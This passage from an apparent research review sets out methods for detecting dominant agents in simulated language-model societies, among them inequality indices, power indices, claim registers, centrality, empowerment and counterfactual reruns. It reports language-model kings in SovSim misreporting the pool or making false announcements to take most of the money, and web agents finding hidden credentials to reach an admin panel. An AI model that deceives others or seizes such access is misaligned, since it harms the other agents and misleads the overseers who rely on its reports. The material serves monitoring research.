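The two indices are still worth calculating. They require only the agents' balances, which most simulations already record, so researchers can update them every round without knowing the rules or reading private messages. When adjusted for group size, they also allow rough comparisons between societies.

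The Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl index work well once a dominant agent turns its power into wealth. When Borah let SovSim's Llama-3.3-70B king misreport the size of the pool, the king took 87% of the remaining money instead of 40%, and payoff equality fell from 0.855 to 0.604. With a GPT-4o-mini king, which took nearly everything in either case, equality fell from 0.653 to 0.551. An observer would have had good reason to investigate both societies.

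The Gini coefficient is more informative when compared with a baseline. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) measures the popularity of 48 songs among simulated listeners running on 13 models. The average coefficient was 0.446 when agents chose independently, 0.706 under weak social influence and 0.794 under strong influence. Strong influence raised it for every model. The increase was therefore a reliable sign that agents were following one another, but it did not show which songs had benefited or which agents the others had followed.

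### Inequality without dominance

Holdings can also become unequal because a leader takes less than everyone else. Suppose eight agents catch 28 tons of fish in total. In one group, the leader takes 7 tons and the others take 3 each. In another, the leader takes nothing and the others take 4 each. The Gini coefficient is 0.125 and the Herfindahl index is 0.143 in both groups, so neither index can be used to tell whether the leader took more or less than the others.

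This happened to some extent in AgentElect. With eight GPT-4o agents, catches were less equal under a fixed altruistic leader than under a prosocial one. The altruistic leader took only about 3 tons per cycle, while the others averaged about 4.6. That difference alone would produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.04, less than half the 0.10 that Faulkner and colleagues measured, so the followers must also have differed from one another.

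Group decisions can have an even larger effect. In Rehm's harshest setting, agents that voted on laws reached the last round without anyone starving in 11 of 40 runs when they used extended reasoning, compared with one of 40 without it. In all 11, they had reduced the size of the group by law. The average Gini coefficient of total catches was 0.174, against 0.112 under a dictator. The margins of error overlap, but anyone who took a high coefficient as a sign of a dictator would have suspected the voting groups first.

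## Signals that would reveal dominance when holdings are equal

An observer can look for a dominant agent by reading the simulation's rules, examining the record of what the agents did, or rerunning the simulation with one agent changed. This is easier in a language-model society than in a human one, because researchers can read every rule, log every message and return to an earlier state. No single check detects every source of dominance, and the most informative checks are expensive to run.

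### Power indices after a rule change

A power index is the natural starting point wherever agents vote. Calculating one requires the voting rule, the number of votes each agent has and any delegations, but no record of how anyone voted. Researchers should recalculate it after every change to the rules or delegations, because a small amendment can shift a lot of power even when every agent keeps the same number of votes.

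*The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) gives the example of three players with 8, 7 and 2 votes. If a decision needs 9 votes, any two players can pass it, so all three are equally powerful. The table extends the example to higher thresholds.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a decision | Shapley–Shubik shares |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Any two players | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
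| 10 | The largest player with either of the others | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 11 | The two largest players together | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

Raising the threshold from 9 to 10 gives the largest player a veto and doubles its power. Raising it to 11 leaves the smallest player with no power.

Delegations can have equally abrupt effects. Suppose five agents, A to E, have one vote each and a decision needs three votes. If D and E delegate to each other, both votes are lost in Zhang and Grossi's model because neither agent casts one. A, B and C must then all agree, so each of them gains a veto.

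In large groups, it can be hard to compute whether an agent's power has risen. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra proved that deciding in which of two weighted voting games a player has more power is PP-complete, for both the Banzhaf and the Shapley–Shubik index. PP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised program can answer correctly even slightly more than half the time. A PP-complete problem is as hard as any in that class, which includes all of NP, so a method that is fast for every large group is very unlikely to exist.

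Computing how often an agent is pivotal is practical even in large groups. Ten agents have only 1,024 combinations of yes and no votes, which a computer can check almost instantly. For thousands of agents, a program can draw random orders in which they might join a group of supporters and count how often a given agent is pivotal. If the agent is pivotal in a share of 0.6 of all possible orders, an estimate from 10,000 random orders will be within 0.01 of that share about 95% of the time, however large the group is. Distinguishing a share of 0.200 from one of 0.201 would take more than a million orders, but finding a dominant agent doesn't require that precision.

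Power indices can detect vetoes, unequal votes and delegated votes. They miss secret pacts, the right to propose and control over information, because none of these is part of the voting rule.

### A register of possible claims

To find the many forms of leverage that don't involve voting, a researcher can list the most that each agent could take, block or undo in its next move. A program can update this list every round from the rules and the current state of the simulation.

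In SovSim, a register of extraction rights would list $30 for each peasant and everything that remains in the pool for the king. If the peasants leave $84, the king can take all of it. The GPT-4o king would have stood out in the register from the first round, although the king took a large share only in the twelfth. In a simulation like GovSim, an earlier common-pool game that Borah describes as giving every agent identical extraction rights, every agent would have the same entry, so any dominance would have to come from something other than those rights.

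The register should also include the harm that each claim could do. Taking the last $84 costs each peasant $21 immediately and ends the game. If each peasant would have earned $20 in each of the eleven remaining rounds, each loses $241 in total. By comparison, when a peasant takes its full $30, each of the others loses $7.50.

The register should also list rights to delete or exclude. Rehm's dictator could enact a law removing any other agent, and anyone with the exposed Moltbook key could rewrite the whole database. Where agents act through software tools, their permissions are a good starting point for the register.

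The register works best for privileged rights written into the rules. It would miss the advantage of SovSim's boss, which moves last but has the same $30 limit as its workers. It would also miss an agent that leads by persuasion, since nobody can list every message the agent might send. Nor would it catch an agent whose plan takes several moves that are each harmless on their own.

### Proposals, requests and reports

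The simplest signal in the record is the share of an agent's proposals that pass:

pass rateᵢ = (proposals by i that passed) / (all proposals by i)

The share of each agent's proposals that pass can be calculated from just the author and result of each proposal, and it can point to an agent that keeps making the laws. One agent's rate means little without the others' for comparison, because every agent's rate may be high. In Emergence World's Claude town, for example, nearly every vote was in favour. When there are few proposals, a difference between agents could also easily be chance. If 9 of one agent's 10 proposals pass and 6 of another's 10, the 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 60% to 98% and 31% to 83%.

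An agent may also have a high pass rate because it proposes what the others already want. Researchers can check this by privately asking every agent what it prefers before the discussion begins. In an honest majority vote on a yes-or-no question, the option that most agents prefer should usually win. If the less popular option keeps winning and the same agent always prefers it, that agent probably has some power over the others.

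This method should work well against the nested pacts among nine agents. When A controls every decision, it always gets the result it wants. If preferences are independent and evenly split, each of the others gets its preferred result half the time, whereas each of the nine would get it 64% of the time without the pacts. However, the method depends on honest answers, and an agent that changes minds with good arguments would look much like one that holds its allies to a promise.

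Detecting dominance through agenda setting requires a different record, because an agenda setter's main power is to keep things off the ballot. The record should show what share of requests with enough support to pass never reach a vote. That share would have been high in Ali's bargaining experiment, where the proposer usually ignored requests for a plan that would benefit everyone. This measure misses the agenda setter's power if agents stop making requests because they expect a refusal.

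When an agent has private information, a researcher can compare what it reported with what it knew. This is easy in a simulation, where the program stores the true state. The comparison would have exposed the o3 king in SovSim, whose false announcements hardly affected payoff equality. When an agent relays messages, the researcher can compare the text the sender wrote with the text the recipient got. Neither comparison would catch an agent that misleads others by choosing which true facts to pass on, and both would flag honest mistakes.

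### Network centrality and the trading line

A record of who contacts whom also makes it possible to calculate how central each agent is. Degree is the number of other agents that an agent is linked to:

kᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if agents i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest routes between others:

bᵢ = Σ σₛₜ(i) / σₛₜ

The sum covers every pair of other agents, s and t. σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes between them, and σₛₜ(i) is the number of those that pass through i. Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a high score if its neighbours have high scores:

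λxᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

where λ is a constant that depends on the network.

The sole relay in the five-agent society would score highest on all three formulas. It has a degree of 4 and a betweenness of 6, while each of the others has 1 and 0, and its eigenvector score is twice theirs. Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016), in *Networks*, point out that people who connect otherwise separate groups may expect favours in return for the information they pass on. An agent that received these favours as votes or easier jobs would gain influence without gaining money.

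Being well connected is different from having others depend on you. For example, suppose three traders are connected in a line, A–B–C, and each possible trade creates 10 units for the two traders to divide. B has the highest degree (2 against 1), the highest betweenness (1 against 0) and the highest eigenvector score (about 1.4 times that of A or C).

If B may trade with only one neighbour per round, A and C have to compete. Whichever of them B rejects earns nothing, so if C offers B 6 units, A has a reason to offer 7, and B can end up with nearly all 10. If B may trade with both, A and C no longer have to compete. If A refuses a trade, both A and B lose their share of it, so neither has a clear advantage in bargaining over it. The network and all three centrality scores are the same in both cases, but A and C depend heavily on B only in the first.

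Bozzo and Franceschet propose a different equation for networks in which trading with one neighbour rules out trading with another:

xᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ / xⱼ

Here an agent is powerful if its neighbours are weak. The difference from centrality is clearest in a line of five traders.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
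| Eigenvector centrality (highest = 1) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Power, with the adjustment described below | 0.49 | 3.45 | 0.72 | 3.45 | 0.49 |

C is the most central trader by betweenness and eigenvector centrality, but B and D are more powerful because C has to bargain with them, while they can turn to A and E instead.

The power equation has no exact solution for a line of three agents. A and C would each score 1/x_B, so B's equation becomes x_B = 2x_B, which is impossible for a positive number. Bozzo and Franceschet solve this by giving every agent a little power that doesn't depend on its position, which adds α/xᵢ to the right-hand side. The table uses α = 0.1. In the line of three, B's score is about 10 times A's when α is 0.1 but 1.6 times when α is 1, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the gap.

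An important signal in message traffic is an agent that the others cannot route around. In *Middlemen and Contestation in Directed Networks*, Sims and Gilles (2016) define a middleman as an agent that lies on every path between at least two others. They show that betweenness does not reliably identify middlemen. In a ring of five, for example, every agent has a betweenness of 1, but none is a middleman because messages can travel the other way round. A program can find middlemen by removing each agent in turn and checking whether any two others can no longer reach each other.

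Sims and Gilles also measure how secure a middleman's position is by counting the links that others would have to add or remove to get around it. The relay in the five-agent society would no longer control any communication among the other four if they formed a chain, which takes three new two-way links. If the rules allow agents to make such links, the relay's position is much weaker than its betweenness suggests.

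An agent may have high centrality only because it talks a lot or, as with AgentElect's counts of mentions, because the others often criticise it. A high score is a good reason to look at the agent more closely, but it is weak evidence of control.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect the future. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, calculate it from records of agents at work, without needing to know what the agents want. Their measure is the average of

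log₂ [P(s\* | s, a) / P(s\* | s)]

over the situations, actions and futures that occur. Here s is the current state, a is the agent's action and s\* is a later state. The ratio shows how much knowing the action improves a prediction of what follows. Suppose a king is equally likely to take everything or nothing, and the two choices lead to clearly different futures. Knowing its choice is then worth 1 bit.

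Counting states is difficult when text can describe the same state in many ways, so Song and colleagues trained a neural network to make the estimates. In text versions of a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with values they could calculate directly. They also tested agents on a shop's website, where an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use the administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094, a negative value that is an artefact of the estimate. A monitor might therefore detect an agent acquiring new powers that nobody had listed in advance.

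The measure has a serious weakness for detecting dominance because it depends on what the agent tends to do. A king that could take everything but always holds back scores 0 bits, since it always makes the same choice. Calculating the highest score that any pattern of choices could produce would correct this. Song and colleagues did so for their games, but it is much harder in an open-ended society.

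Erratic behaviour can also raise an agent's empowerment score. In one web environment, a Qwen model strayed to external sites in 40% of its runs, which inflated its score even though it was failing the task. In a customer-service test, smaller models scored higher because they made many different invalid requests and received a variety of error messages. Song and colleagues also warn that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so it is a poor signal of persuasion.

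### Rerunning a simulation with one agent changed

A counterfactual test measures dominance most directly. The researcher saves the state of the simulation, changes one agent and runs the rest many times, then does the same with nothing changed. The effect of agent i on agent j is

Δᵢ→ⱼ = (average outcome for j with i changed) − (average outcome for j with nothing changed)

Dominance requires an agent to affect the others far more than they affect it. With n agents, the difference is

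gapᵢ = Σⱼ |Δᵢ→ⱼ| / (n−1) − Σⱼ |Δⱼ→ᵢ| / (n−1)

where both sums leave out i itself. This is a group version of Emerson's power advantage. The outcome has to include whatever is at stake. If an agent decides who does which job but never touches anyone's money, a test that records only money will find nothing.

For example, under SovSim's payoff formula, if the three peasants take $12 each and the king takes $24, each peasant earns 19 and the king earns 23. The table shows the effects of three possible changes in that round, assuming everyone else behaves as before.

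| Change to one agent | If the king changes: effect on each peasant | If one peasant changes: effect on the king | King's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence it, so it takes nothing | +6 | +3 | 3 |
| Replace it with a neutral copy that takes $12 | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Make it take as much as the rules allow | −15 | −4.5 | 10.5 |

In every row, the king affects the peasants more than a peasant affects the king, but the size of the gap depends on how the agent's behavior is changed. Replacing the king with a neutral copy shows the effect of its actual conduct, while having it make the most extreme permitted choice shows the effect it could have. A large gap alone is not evidence of harm, because the sign of the effect also matters. If the others do worse when a neutral copy replaces an agent, the agent was helping them.

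When agents have made a pact, the timing of the change matters. Suppose A is the only one of nine agents that wants a rule, and the nested pacts deliver five votes for it. Reversing any of those five public votes defeats the rule, so all five agents look equally powerful. Changing what an agent wants before the first private vote is a better test of power. The rule fails if A no longer wants it, but B's own preference makes no difference.

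A worked example can hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, but this isn't adequate for a real test. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a changed action alters the history behind later decisions, so researchers must rerun the play that follows to see the effect on the whole system. The other agents might compensate for a king's greed or panic and empty the pool.

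### Noise and hidden causes

Language models respond differently from run to run. Suppose a peasant's payoff has a standard deviation of 10 between reruns. With 20 changed and 20 unchanged reruns, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6, enough to hide an effect of 3. With 200 of each, the margin is about 2. Noise also makes absolute effects look larger than they are, because positive and negative errors don't cancel. Comparing two sets of unchanged reruns shows how large an effect can appear by chance.

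*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that runs such tests on the steps of a single agent's work. It restores the state before a step and can sample the decision again, force a different action, replace what the agent observed, edit its history or switch its model. Replacing an observation would be especially useful in a society where one agent controls what the others are told, because a researcher could give them the truth and see whether they acted differently. Shah notes that the output of models on shared servers can vary even with randomness set to zero, so the tool reports how often a replay matches the original.

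Rerunning from an early step also lets every later decision turn out differently, which can make an irrelevant early step look like the cause. Shah therefore blames the last step at which redoing the decision still changes the outcome. In a society, another safeguard is to compare changed reruns with unchanged ones from the same saved state, since later decisions can vary in both.

When two causes work together, changing one at a time can be misleading. Shah tested a case in which a failure occurred only if two steps both had errors. Because correcting either error would prevent the failure, each step seemed fully responsible. Shah then used the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over every combination of the other steps. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. They totaled 0.909, close to the true value of 0.91, but the test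 used a tiny artificial system with a known answer.

### Choosing whom to change and how

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, tested several ways of measuring an agent's contribution to a team. In teams managed by a coordinator, measuring by removal attributed most of the importance to a few agents. When an agent kept its role but its model was switched, importance was spread much more evenly, with scores of 0.58 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 means perfectly equal. Removing a coordinator can stop a team from working, so removal mostly measures the team's need for the role rather than the effect of the agent's choices. Replacing the agent with a neutral copy in the same role is therefore usually a better test of dominance.

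Asking a language model to predict the rerun's result takes far less compute, but Lu and colleagues found it unreliable. On a Minecraft planning task, the model's prediction disagreed with the real result in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because it predicted success when the team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5-mini. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a language model only to judge individual causal links within one recorded run. This may be easier than predicting a whole rerun, but a researcher should still confirm any finding of dominance with actual reruns.

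Changing one agent at a time is often a reasonable substitute for the full Shapley calculation. The two methods' rankings had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 across types of change, and the substitute used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The correlations fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 on an office task where two agents had the same role, because either could cover for the other. A dominant alliance could escape detection in the same way if any member could take over as leader. Researchers who suspect such an alliance should change two or more agents together.

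The result can also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In a team of medical agents, replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06. Similarly, an agent can dominate decisions about work but have little effect on trade.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applies the Shapley value to societies of 10 or 20 agents. It traces events such as a market crash back to individual actions by replacing different sets of actions with safe ones. A smaller test, with four agents and five time steps, compared estimated Shapley values with exact ones. With 1,000 samples, their cosine similarity was usually above 0.99, where 1 means that the two sets of scores are in identical proportions.

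Removing the ten highest-scoring actions reduced risk in the simulated market by 51% to 78%, depending on the model. The effect of removing ten random actions ranged from a 5% increase in risk to an 8% reduction. The method worked less well elsewhere. In a simulated economy running on Qwen-Plus, removing the three highest-scoring actions increased risk by 32%, although the rival methods did worse.

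Tang and colleagues also calculate a Gini coefficient of the agents' contributions to risk, with averages from 0.33 to 0.61. Because it measures inequality in influence, this coefficient is much closer to a measure of dominance than a Gini coefficient of holdings. But their reruns replay the remaining actions exactly as the agents first chose them, so no agent can respond to the change. If one agent's message persuades nine others to sell, removing the message leaves their nine sales in place. The method would therefore understate the influence of an agent that leads others.

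### The cost of testing many agents

Full reruns quickly become expensive. With ten agents and 15 rounds left, 50 reruns for each agent plus 50 unchanged ones make 550 reruns, or 82,500 decisions if every agent makes one decision per round. Researchers can save money by testing only the agents that stand out on other signals, plus a few random ones for comparison.

Very simple societies can be studied with less computation. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studies agents that choose between two words and remember their last five interactions. A table of how likely the model is to choose each word in every possible memory state makes it possible to simulate up to 100,000 rounds without calling the model again. Earlier work found that such tables closely reproduce the models' actual behaviour. *MACIE* (2025) uses a more general method, in which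 a learned causal model predicts how everyone responds when one agent follows a baseline policy, though the results can only be as accurate as that model.

Identifying the likely leader before the simulation starts would take even less work. Minegishi and colleagues gave each model its own starting label in the naming game. They leave open whether testing a model outside the group, to measure how strongly it sticks to the majority label in its memory, could predict which label will win.

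*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a fast alternative to reruns for very large societies. Its formula divides responsibility for a group-level number among a million agents in about 9 milliseconds, while the sampled Shapley method took about 15 minutes. The formula is fast because it uses recorded features, such as followers and posts, without rerunning anything. For the same reason, a large share does not mean the agent caused the outcome, according to the paper.

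The same paper shows why choosing which agents to test by their prominence is risky. Across all 1.67 million active users of the social network Bluesky, the tenth with the most followers accounted for 24% of the activity measure. In samples of 100 users from only the most visible 5%, the top tenth accounted for 48%. Someone who tests only the most prominent members of a large society may overestimate their importance and miss the dominant agent.

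### Matching the signals to the sources

The table gives the most useful signal for each source of dominance.

| Source of dominance | Best signal | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged rights under the rules | Register of possible claims | Rules, permissions and current state | Misses plans that take several moves |
| Control of the agenda | Supported requests that never reach a vote | Requests, preferences and ballots | Agents may stop asking |
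| Veto | Power index, including the power to prevent action | Voting rule and votes | Misses the right to propose |
| Delegated votes | Power index recalculated after each delegation | Current delegations | Misses informal deference |
| Leadership or coordination | Reruns with a neutral copy of the leader | Saved states and many reruns | Noise and cost |
| Alliances | Repeated wins for the option that fewer agents privately preferred, followed by reruns | Private preferences and saved states | Agents may not answer honestly |
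| Private information | Reports compared with the truth, followed by reruns with the truth revealed | True state, messages and saved states | The comparison misses selective use of true facts |

Researchers should start by compiling the register of possible claims and calculating the power indices, because these can reveal a privileged agent before it acts. They should update both after every change to the rules, permissions or delegations. While the simulation runs, a program can easily track pass rates, missing requests and false reports, and use centrality to suggest which agents to examine more closely.

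The researcher should then rerun the simulation for the agents that stand out, starting by replacing one agent at a time with a neutral copy and trying pairs or larger groups if the voting record suggests an alliance. If an agent has a large gap, the signs of its effects on the others show whether it is helping or hurting them. Repeating the test from saved states several rounds apart will show whether its influence lasts.
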